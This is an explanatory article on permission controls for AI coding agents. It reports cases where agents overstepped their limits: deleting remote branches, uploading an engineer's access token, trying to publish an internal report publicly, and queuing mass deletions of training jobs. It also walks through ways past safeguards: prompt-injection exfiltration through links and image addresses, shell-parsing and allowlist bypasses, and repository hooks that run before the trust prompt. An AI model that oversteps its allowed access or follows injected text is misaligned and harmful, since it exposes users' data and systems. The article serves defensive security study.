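# Information leakage and code execution under permission-based controls for AI agents

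## What does a permission system for an AI agent control?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing again. Two widely used programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read and edit a project's files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and fetch web pages. The model itself only produces text, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions. The permission system is the part of the harness that determines whether an action goes ahead, stops or waits for approval.

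The system makes that decision separately for each tool call, a single action that the model requests, such as reading a file or running one command. Much of what goes wrong under permission systems results from judging each call separately.

### One task through the loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. On the first turn, the model requests the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The harness checks the request against the user's settings, runs the command and returns the output, which shows three failures. On the second turn, the model requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file, and the harness returns them. On the third turn, the model requests an edit to auth.ts and another run of the tests, which now pass. The fourth turn is a short message to the user with no tool call, so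 the loop ends.

The loop continues after a refusal. The harness sends the model a rejection message instead of the result, and the model typically tries something else or reports that it could not continue.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex appends the output of each tool call to the prompt and sends the whole, longer prompt back to the model. So by the third turn of the auth.ts job, the model's context (all the text it works from) holds the user's request, the harness's instructions, the test output and two source files, and any of these can influence the model's next request. Codex marks messages with roles to indicate how much weight the model should give them, but the harness cannot make the model follow this guidance.

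The permission check happens once in this cycle, between the request and its execution. It covers the text of the command `npm test`, but not what the tests do when they run, or where the contents of auth.ts go after the model reads them, unless a later tool call is itself checked.

### Allow, ask and deny

A permission rule is a setting that allows a kind of tool call, forbids it or makes the harness ask first. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness in Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrower rule gets no precedence, so a user who denies every command for Amazon's cloud service cannot then allow just the one that lists stored files. Codex has the same three outcomes, called allow, prompt and forbidden, and according to OpenAI's *Rules*, it also applies the strictest matching rule. Both products split simple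 chains of commands into their parts before matching, so that allowing the first command does not also allow a forbidden second one.

The harness, not the model, enforces these rules. Telling the agent in a prompt never to publish its changes affects what the model tries, but not what the harness permits. A deny rule therefore still applies when the model has been thoroughly misled, which is the main strength of permission rules. Their weakness is that a shell rule matches the text of a command. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

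When a call needs approval, the user can often approve it permanently. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, the user can allow it once or allow it and skip future prompts for any command that begins with those two words. The second option saves an allow rule in a settings file for the repository (the project's store of code and its history), and the rule applies to every future session there, whatever the task. Approval of a file edit lasts only until the session ends. Codex saves its allow rules in the user's personal settings. A Codex allow rule both skips the prompt and lets the command run outside the sandbox, the environment that otherwise limits which files and network addresses a program can reach.

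One keystroke thus turns a decision about one action into a standing rule for a whole group of similar actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission prompts.

If no rules are set, the product's defaults determine what the agent can do without approval. Traditionally, the agent can read freely but needs the user's approval for everything else. Claude Code's Manual mode still works this way. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists reads as the only actions that run without approval, while most edits, shell commands and network requests wait for the user.

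On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, instead of manual mode, the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November, its documentation listed auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the reviewer here, approves or blocks tool calls in place of the user. Part of the motive was approval fatigue, since users were approving 97% of the prompts they saw. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits inside the project skip the reviewer. Edits skip it because a developer can inspect them afterwards through version control, the system that records every change to the code.

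Codex requires approval for different actions. For a folder under version control, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends letting the agent read files, edit them and run commands inside the project without asking, in a sandbox with no network access. Codex asks only before editing files outside the project or accessing the network.

| Setting | Read files | Edit project files | Run shell commands | Use the network |
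|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Runs unasked | Asks the user | Asks the user, except for commands that only read | Asks the user |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Runs unasked | Runs unasked | Reviewer model decides in most cases | Reviewer model decides in most cases |
| Codex, version-controlled folder | Runs unasked | Runs unasked | Runs unasked inside the sandbox | Asks the user |
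| Codex, read-only mode | Runs unasked | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of the Codex arrangement from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user in manual approval mode. The proportions vary with the task and the configuration, but on these numbers the approval step governs about 7% of the agent's actions, and the sandbox has to control the rest.

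All four settings in the table let the agent read, which is understandable because reading changes nothing and a prompt for every file would make the product too tedious to use. But reading can also bring private data and text written by strangers into the same context.

### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent needs restraining rules because it starts out with nearly all of its user's access. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Unix and Windows run a program with the rights of the person who started it, and the user starts the harness. Developers mostly want this, because fixing one bug may take the compiler, the package manager, the version-control login and a cloud account, and nobody can list in advance which of them a given job will need. So the permission system starts with all of the user's rights and withholds some.

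An agent's tools don't all come under the same restraints. Users can connect outside services to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Bolin noted in January 2026 that the Codex sandbox applied only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers had to enforce their own guardrails.

The security term for rights of this kind is ambient authority. A program uses ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an operation, such as a file to open for writing, and the system grants the request because of who is running the program. The name itself carries no permission, so the system has no way to determine whose purposes the request serves. A program that acts for several parties can therefore end up using one party's rights to carry out a request from another.

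*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account of that failure, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on which language features people used, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in SYSX, the directory that held the compiler and the statistics file. The billing file was in SYSX too. One user learned its name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing records.

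Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds problems with each. The compiler could reject any file name in SYSX, but someone with proper access might have a good reason to send output there. It could reject the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the licence, and nobody could have noticed the error without re-examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

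Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to specify which one a request relied on. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, then found that some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. A user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it, and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

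A coding agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds the user's authority and reads text by other people, and file paths, web addresses and commands from that text can turn up in its next tool call. If anything, the agent's case is harder. Tymshare's compiler had separate code for the statistics and for the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such separation between the user's request and the stranger's text. Both sit in one context and produce the next tool call together, and the call doesn't record which of them was responsible unless the system labels data and carries the labels along. Like the SYSX licence, a permission rule for `npm test` determines whether the session may do something, but not on whose behalf.

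### Four causes of a dangerous action

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. Anthropic says such text can come from files, web pages and tool output. In the auth.ts job, a comment in the test file would be a prompt injection if someone other than the user wrote it and the model followed it as an instruction. OpenAI gives a similar warning about network access and web search, which bring in text from strangers.

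An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, one of which is injection. Another is overeagerness, where the agent understands the user's goal but goes further towards it than the user would approve, perhaps by using a password it happened to find. A third is an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for example by assuming that a shared resource is a test copy. The last is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

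In cases from Anthropic's internal log, agents deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) on a remote server after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all of these to overeagerness, but misinterpreting an instruction sounds at least as much like an honest mistake, and the distinction is probably not worth insisting on.

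The distinction between injection and the other causes matters more because attackers, unlike accidents, can adapt to a control. Someone who plants instructions can test them against the same product beforehand and keep the version that works. Anthropic's position is that the defence is the same in every case, which is to block the action. That is true for any one action, but a good record at catching accidents is weak evidence that a control will stop attacks.

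### Two harms, and what an attacker can do

Whatever the cause, the damage is a loss of confidentiality or integrity. Confidentiality is lost when private data reaches someone who is not entitled to it, and sending it there is called exfiltration. Integrity is lost when a file, a database, a cloud account's settings, or the code that runs on the user's machine changes when it should not. Anthropic describes a near miss of each kind among its own staff, both of which the reviewer model stopped. In one session, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. In another, Claude set about killing processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of GPUs.

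The two harms require different checks at the sink, the place where an action has its consequence, such as a network destination or a protected file. Protecting confidentiality requires knowing what the agent has already read and who will receive what it now sends. Protecting integrity requires knowing who influenced the action, or who wrote the code that is about to run. Untrusted code that runs with the user's rights can read and send whatever the user could, so a failure of integrity easily becomes a failure of confidentiality.

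The attacker considered here can write something the agent will read, such as a web page, a bug report, a file in a repository, or a software package that the project depends on. They cannot change the user's request, the harness or the model, and have no login on the user's machine. They can see only what arrives somewhere public or at a server they control. It is prudent to assume that they also know the defences well, because Codex's code is open, including the default policy for its reviewer model, and both companies publish the syntax of their rules.

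A project can carry some of its permission settings inside its repository, where a stranger may have written them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code ignores a project settings file that would start sessions in auto mode or with permission prompts switched off. Codex loads a project's own rules only if the user trusts the project's configuration. Both limits are presumably meant to stop a repository's author from setting the permissions of everyone who opens it.

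## How can a series of permitted actions leak private data?

Whether a tool call leaks anything often depends on earlier calls, which a permission rule doesn't take into account. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Tether*. An agent works with `data/servers.csv`, which holds a company's private inventory, and `scratch/report.txt`, a harmless status report. The user wants the agent to consult the inventory for local checks and to upload status reports to GitHub, a code-hosting site outside the company. The inventory must not go there.

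The agent uploads the report. It then copies the inventory over the report, so the file keeps its name but now holds private data. It then asks to upload the report again with exactly the same command.

| Request | What the report holds beforehand | Verdict the user would want |
|---|---|---|
| Upload `scratch/report.txt` | Status report | Allow |
| Copy `data/servers.csv` to `scratch/report.txt` | Status report | Allow |
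| Upload `scratch/report.txt` | Private inventory | Deny |

### Why a more detailed rule does not help

A rule without memory depends only on the command, so the same command always gets the same verdict. If the rule allows the upload command, the harness permits both uploads and the inventory leaks. If the rule denies it, the harness blocks both, and the user cannot post a harmless report. Adding detail to the rule does not help, because the two requests have the same program, file and destination.

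A rule can also make the harness ask the user for approval, but the user then sees two identical prompts. To answer them differently, the user has to remember the copy made between them and work out how it changed the file. A user who chose "don't ask again" at the first prompt, when the action was harmless, may never see the second.

Blocking the copy is a poor fix. Copying a file within one machine discloses nothing to anyone, and an agent that may read the inventory can write its contents to another file in many ordinary ways. The rules would have to anticipate all of them, and each extra rule would probably block some legitimate work too.

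The decision to allow or block a command has to depend on the state of the files as well as on the command. In Tether, every file has a label, such as Public or Sensitive, and a copy takes on the label of its source. A single rule permits an upload only if the file's label is Public, so it allows the first upload and blocks the second.

Simpler kinds of memory are inadequate. Sistla and colleagues point out that if the harness only keeps a log of past events, a policy has to reconstruct the data's path over a fixed number of steps, and the data may have taken more steps than that. An even simpler approach is to block all uploads once the model has read something private. That would block the upload of an unrelated public file, and it would miss this leak, because the copy command transfers the inventory from one file to the other without its contents entering the model's context.

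### Reading a web page also sends data

The upload in that example at least looks like an upload. An agent can also send data with a request that looks like reading.

A program fetches a page by sending its address to the site's server. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an address can contain data as well as a destination, and that websites commonly record the addresses visitors request. If a model includes a private detail in an address, whoever runs the server can find it in the log, regardless of what page the server returns. The user may not notice, because loading an image or previewing a link makes the same kind of request in the background.

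An agent with "read-only" web access does not change the pages it fetches, but every request still sends information to the server. A permission system that puts fetching a page in the same class as reading a local file therefore treats a sink, a point where data can leave the system, as harmless.

OpenAI considers a list of trusted sites an incomplete remedy, partly because a trusted site may forward the request elsewhere, and partly because a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. ChatGPT instead checks the exact address against an index of public web pages. A crawler builds this index without access to any user's conversations, so an address already in it is unlikely to contain the current user's secrets, and ChatGPT can load it automatically. For any other address, the agent tries a different site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI's *Designing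 agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the warning can show the user the information about to leave, which is much more useful than a bare request for approval.

The index check needs no record of what the agent has read because it holds up every unknown address, including harmless ones. Denying both uploads of the report also stops harmless activity along with leaks, but it is much more disruptive. OpenAI limits its guarantee to data that leaks quietly through the address itself, so the page may still contain instructions that mislead the agent.

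### The lethal trifecta

Nobody has to attack the agent for the inventory to leak. An overeager or mistaken agent could make the same three requests. Deliberate theft needs a way for an outsider to steer the agent, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the combination that provides it:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
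- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. A model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from, so an attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that lead the agent to read the private data and send it to them.

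Each ingredient is usually an ordinary permission that the user grants for a good reason, often at a different time from the others. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes the ingredients easy to combine because it encourages people to use tools from different suppliers together. Sometimes a single tool supplies them all. Willison's example is GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that others could see.

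When researchers report such a flaw in a finished product, the vendor usually blocks the route by which data leaves, but no vendor can do that for a set of tools the user assembled. Willison has little faith in products that detect injected instructions, because even if one catches 95% of attacks, an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. In 2025 he advised users to avoid the combination altogether.

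Anthropic has since disputed how much of that advice still holds. In August 2026, after the company published test results for auto mode, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison writes that he would like to believe this but wants more independent confirmation. Both sides accept that the combination is dangerous without a reviewer model, but they disagree about whether adding one can make it safe.

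The trifecta describes theft, so it is a poor test for leaks in general. An agent that has private data and a way to send it out can leak it by accident, as in the case of the internal report that Claude nearly published. The trifecta also doesn't cover injected instructions that delete or alter things without sending anything out.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the idea to cover that second kind of harm. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

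- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

If an agent needs all three in a single session, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it.

Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, which reads the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message could instruct it to forward private mail to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting Email-Bot process mail only from trusted senders, denying it access to any real inbox, or requiring a person to check drafts to untrusted recipients before it sends them.

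An agent may also switch between configurations during a session. It could start with internet access and no access to sensitive data, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Meta calls this a one-way switch. Because the session has already taken in untrusted text, restoring communication would combine untrusted input, sensitive access and external communication in one session. The switch is, in effect, a minimal record of what the agent has done.

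Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule for covering changes of state, but objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", including untrusted input together with the power to change things. An agent with those two properties can do harm even without access to private data or systems. Willison noted that making an exception for this pair would complicate a rule that otherwise permits any two properties.

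Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the sensitive category covers any system that matters to the user's security, private or not. An agent without access to such systems can write and communicate freely only where nothing important can break, such as inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply works, but it makes the sensitive category very wide. Meta's diagram includes source code, company secrets and production settings, so a coding agent on a developer's own machine nearly always has access to sensitive data and can change files. For such an agent, the rule only requires that it not read untrusted text without supervision. The rule also counts properties per session, but files persist between sessions. A web page that an agent saves in one session is still untrusted when another session opens it, and the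 harness can account for this only if it recorded that the page came from the web.

Meta doesn't present the rule as sufficient. The rule doesn't cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and a design that satisfies it can still fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Two documented cases

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, trace the leak to a single crafted email. Copilot combined three things it was permitted to do: read a message from an outsider, read the user's private material, and write an answer containing a link. Willison explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025) that the link's address carried the private data out. His short summary says this happened when someone clicked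 the link, but Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click", and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) also reports that the user did not have to do anything.

According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the flaw could have exposed chat histories, documents and files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The attack got past Copilot's classifier for injected instructions and its filter for links. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, though nobody found evidence that criminals had used it.

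The second case concerns Notion, a workspace for documents and databases, which introduced AI agents in September 2025. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes a leak that the security company CodeIntegrity demonstrated within days of the launch. A user uploaded a PDF and asked for a summary. The agent read the PDF, read private client data in the workspace, and used its web search tool. That tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so a search could send the client data to a stranger's server. Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses.

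Notion improved its detection of instructions hidden in files, required the user's approval for suspicious or model-generated links, and let administrators turn off web access. It also lets administrators restrict which addresses agents can open, but concedes that no system offers perfect protection.

A few months later, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated a flaw in the approval step itself. Notion's agent read a job applicant's résumé and a private hiring tracker, then edited the tracker to add an image from an outside site, with the tracker's text in the image's address. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* explains that Notion saved the edit before the user had approved it. The user's browser immediately requested the image, sending the text to the outside site before the user could answer the approval prompt. The leaked data included salary expectations and feedback on candidates. Notion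 put a fix into production on the night of January 7, 2026, after PromptArmor had published the flaw.

The edit to the user's own private page became external communication because displaying the page meant fetching something from outside. A rule for edits would probably have allowed it, since such an edit does not look like external communication. Classifying actions correctly is therefore harder than the trifecta and the Rule of Two suggest.

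### What it costs to remove an ingredient

In *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, the security writer Bruce Schneier writes that the lethal trifecta is "basically the point of AI agents". People want an assistant that can see their private information, read what others send them and act on it.

Willison thinks the outgoing route is by far the easiest ingredient to restrict without making the agent much less useful. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode restricts this route by browsing only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* adds that the setting also disables agent mode, deep research, images from the web and file downloads for analysis. Users can still upload files and generate images. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT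 to block data theft* concludes that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. If so, restricting the outgoing route can still make an agent much less useful, even if restricting either of the other two ingredients would be worse.

Even then, OpenAI does not guarantee that nothing leaks. Injected text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer, and data may also leave through connected apps. For workspaces where administrators choose the apps, OpenAI ranks actions by who could observe their effects. Reading through a trusted app is less likely to send data out, although it may retrieve the data an attacker wants. Writing is riskier, and OpenAI advises against it wherever an outsider might see the result.

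A narrower restriction keeps the product more useful but is easier to get wrong. Claude's chat product had a tool that could open only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. The links left a gap, because a stranger could write a page and choose what it linked to. In July 2026 Willison reported a demonstration by Ayush Paul in which the links that Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it had opened.

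Removing private data suits research on public topics. Meta's example is a web assistant whose browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions. It can search widely and fill in forms, but it can't book a trip on the user's account or answer a question about the user's documents. This option is rarely available for a coding agent, because the private data is usually the code the user wants it to work on.

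Removing untrusted content limits an agent in a different way. If Email-Bot reads only messages from close friends, it cannot summarise the rest of the inbox, where most people would want help. Meta also imagines an internal coding agent that works on production systems and filters everything it reads by author. The organisation must then track who wrote what, and people must review material that the filter wrongly excludes. Without such a review, the filter would presumably block outside bug reports and public documentation.

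Lockdown Mode does not change network access in Codex. The nearest equivalent there is the sandbox without a network connection. Developers who want the agent to look up documentation can turn the connection on, an option labeled "Elevated Risk".

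## Why does allowing a command not settle what code will run?

The inventory leaked because the upload command named a file whose contents had changed. A command that runs code has the same weakness. When a user allows `npm test`, npm runs whatever the "test" line in the project's `package.json` file contains. Usually that line starts a test runner, which finds the project's test files and executes them. The tests load the code they are testing, and that code loads packages written by other people. The permission rule applies only to the text of the command, but the command's effects may depend on thousands of lines in these files.

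All this code runs with the user's rights unless a sandbox restricts it. Deny rules for other commands don't help much, because the harness checks tool calls, not the programs that a test starts.

### Commands that run code from somewhere else

Test runners are one of several everyday tools whose whole purpose is to run code from another file.

| Kind of command | What the rule examines | What determines the effects |
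|---|---|---|
| Test runner, such as `npm test` | The command's name and options | Test files, project code and installed packages |
| Build tool, such as `make` | The name of the thing to build | A build file that lists further commands |
| Interpreter, such as `python report.py` | The interpreter and the script's name | The script and every module it loads |
| Package installer, such as `pip install` | The package's name | The package, its dependencies and any set-up code they include |

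When a user approves a command to install a package, the package's code may not be on the machine yet. In an example from *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to find related work and compare it with a project whose design document is confidential. One of the papers the agent downloads contains an instruction to install a comparison tool. The agent follows it, and the installation puts an attacker's code in a protected directory. When the agent runs the tool on the design document, the tool sends the document to the attacker's server.

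A user who approves each command sees an ordinary installation and then an ordinary comparison, and neither command mentions the attacker's server. In Kim and colleagues' scenario, the user has already approved a series of similar requests and approves these too.

The agent can be as poorly informed as the user. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that agents setting up projects missed a harmful entry in a list of dependencies when they passed the list straight to the installer, though a model could notice the entry by reading the list.

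### Why checking the text beforehand is not enough

Besides matching the command, a harness could open the script, trace everything the script loads and try to work out what will happen.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. Suppose such a checker existed, and we added a final instruction that deletes a file to a program that otherwise deletes nothing. The new program would delete the file only if the original one finishes, so the checker would also determine whether the original finishes. A result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 shows that no procedure can determine this for every program. The same argument rules out a perfect checker for sending data or for any other effect.

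A checker could still be right about most programs, or it could block any program it cannot show to be harmless. The second kind would be safe but would probably block much normal development work. Test suites start other programs, write temporary files and open network connections, and they often choose the names and addresses while running.

In practice, missing information is a bigger obstacle than Turing's result. A program can behave differently depending on the date, the machine, its settings or a reply from a server, and the harness can't read a reply that hasn't arrived. Kim and colleagues point out that even a command with simple syntax can have unpredictable effects, and that one shell call can carry out many file and network operations. Their system observes the effects while the command runs.

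Even the text of a command is hard to interpret, because the shell is a programming language with its own rules for quoting, substitution and redirection. If a harness parses a command differently from the shell, the command it checks is not the one that runs. Claude Code had this problem in 2025. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, errors in parsing shell commands made it possible to bypass the check that a command is read-only. An attacker who could place text in the model's context could then run arbitrary code. Anthropic corrected the parsing in an update.

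A list of safe commands can also permit too much, even when the parser reads each command correctly. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) describes an earlier flaw in which Claude Code's built-in list was too broad, so an agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user. In mcp-shell, a tool that lets agents run shell commands, the default list of permitted programs included the shell itself. OSV's *CVE-2026-55581* (2026) explains that mcp-shell checked only the first word of a command against the list. An agent could therefore run almost anything by starting the command with the shell's name. The flaw affected versions before 0.6.0.

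KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) also found in security advisories from mid-October 2026 that several agents checked something other than what finally ran.

### Approval can outlast the code

A user who chooses "don't ask again" for `npm test` creates a rule that still allows the command after the tests change. The tests may change when the user downloads a colleague's work or updates a package. The agent can also edit them. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's recommended setting let the agent edit project files without asking, so it can write code in one step and run it in the next through a command the user has already approved.

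People mostly want a coding agent to be able to rerun an approved command after changing the code it runs. Fixing a bug means editing the code, running the tests and editing again. If each edit cancelled the approval, the user would face a prompt on every round, with no easy way to tell whether the new code was safe.

Tying approval to exact contents makes more sense for code that is supposed to stay the same, such as a third-party plugin that adds abilities to an agent. A plugin marketplace can review one version and pin it by recording its hash, a short fingerprint that identifies that version. Pinning should ensure that every user receives the code the reviewer saw.

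*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that defeated pinning in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The owner of a plugin's repository could replace a pinned plugin with malicious code without the user clicking anything. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) traces the flaw to the agents, which requested the version with the recorded hash but never verified that the code they received matched it. Even a careful marketplace review could therefore fail to protect users, because the agents did not check that the code they installed was the code that had been reviewed.

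Users cannot pin the version of code that runs on someone else's server. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users can inspect a tool installed on their own machine and fix it at one version, but the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after approval. Anthropic continually reviews the remote tools in its own directory and advises users to treat all others as untrusted, trying them first on fake data.

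A change may also land somewhere other than the path shown in an approval prompt, because that path may include a symbolic link, a small file that redirects reads and writes to another location. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, reports that the security company Wiz found a symbolic link flaw that bypassed approval in six products. The general remedy is to follow the link and then check the real location. Anthropic gives the same advice for the folders that its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, may open.

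### Rules that allow almost anything

Many users have approved far more than a test command. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that, as of June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It also reported that 5% allow any shell command and "another 43% have interpreter rules", such as a rule for every command that begins with `python` or `node`. Anthropic considers these rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing everything, since an interpreter will run any program it is given, and that program can run other commands.

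The wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule had one that allows almost anything. If they are shares of those who had created a rule, a little under half of that group had such a rule, or about 24% of active users. Either way, many people have in effect turned off most of the permission system for shell commands, while it still appears to be working. Anthropic adds that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, but doesn't make clear which share it means.

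An agent that writes short Python scripts to inspect data produces a different command each time, so a rule allowing one exact command prevents almost no later prompts. A rule allowing every command that starts with `python` stops the prompts. It also looks narrower than it is, because it names a single program.

When Claude Code enters auto mode, it drops rules that it recognises as allowing arbitrary code. Permission rules normally take effect before the reviewer model, so a rule that allowed every Python command would let all of them skip the review. Anthropic's list of dropped rules includes blanket shell access, open-ended rules for interpreters, and rules for package manager commands that run a project's scripts. Narrow rules, such as one for code formatters, stay in force.

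Anthropic describes this as a best effort and accepts that any such list will be incomplete. Many programs can start other programs, and new ones keep appearing. The change is also temporary, because Claude Code leaves the settings file as it was and the broad rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone who returns to Manual mode to be more careful gets the old `python` rule back, without the reviewer.

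The reviewer's instructions are to judge an action's real effect, not just its text. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer is supposed to assess the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands together, the reviewer treats the chain as one action. This improves on matching text, and it works best for code the agent wrote during the session, because the reviewer can read the earlier tool call that created it.

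Code that was already in the repository is harder to judge. In the design that Anthropic described when it introduced auto mode, the reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Leaving out the results protects the reviewer from instructions hidden in files, but it also means that the reviewer doesn't receive the contents of an existing test file when the agent reads it.

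The default policy covers part of this gap by blocking code cloned from outside repositories. It still lets the agent install packages already listed as dependencies in the project's manifest, which is reasonable because a developer would normally install them anyway. But the manifest is itself a file in the repository, and its presence there doesn't mean anyone has examined the packages it lists.

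### Code that runs before the user agrees

In the cases above, the user had approved a command, but some flaws let a repository's code run before the user had approved anything.

When coding agents first open a folder, they usually ask whether the user trusts it. This matters because a project can contain settings for the agent, including hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at certain points in a session. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had answered.

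In the most direct case, a developer copies a stranger's repository to review a proposed change, and the repository includes a settings file with a hook. Claude Code used to read project settings at startup, before it displayed the trust prompt, so it would run the hook straight away. In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed something from the folder before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic fixed all three cases by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading or running the project's configuration.

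In the settings-file case, the harness ran the hook itself, so the attacker did not need to deceive the model. Permission rules had no model request to match. Anthropic now advises developers of similar products to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request arriving from the internet, even though both feel local.

Anthropic's published advisories include two flaws that could let startup code run before the user had trusted a project. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) records a bug in the trust prompt that let a project's code run before the user accepted. Another entry at GitLab concerns Yarn, a package manager for JavaScript. Even a command that only requests Yarn's version number loads the project's configuration and plugins, so when Claude Code checked the version in an untrusted folder, code from that folder could run. Updates fixed both flaws.

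Waiting for the user's agreement only works if the folder cannot influence whether the harness asks for it. Two advisories from 2026 concern failures of exactly that kind:

- GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) reports that Claude Code read the permission mode from settings files, including the repository's own, before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. A repository could therefore select the mode that skips permission prompts, and the trust prompt would not appear.
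- NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, reports that Claude Code relied on a file in the repository to work out whether the user already trusted the folder, without validating the file's contents. A malicious repository could pass for a trusted one, and its hooks would run immediately. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.84.

Other agents have had trouble with Git, the most widely used version control program, whose configuration can name programs to run during routine operations. NVD's *CVE-2026-67623* describes how Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral, checked a repository's status without turning this feature off. The seemingly read-only check ran a program named in the repository's configuration. The flaw affected versions before 2.23.3. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor,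 and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws involving Git configuration across seven coding agents, four of them still unfixed when the article appeared in September.

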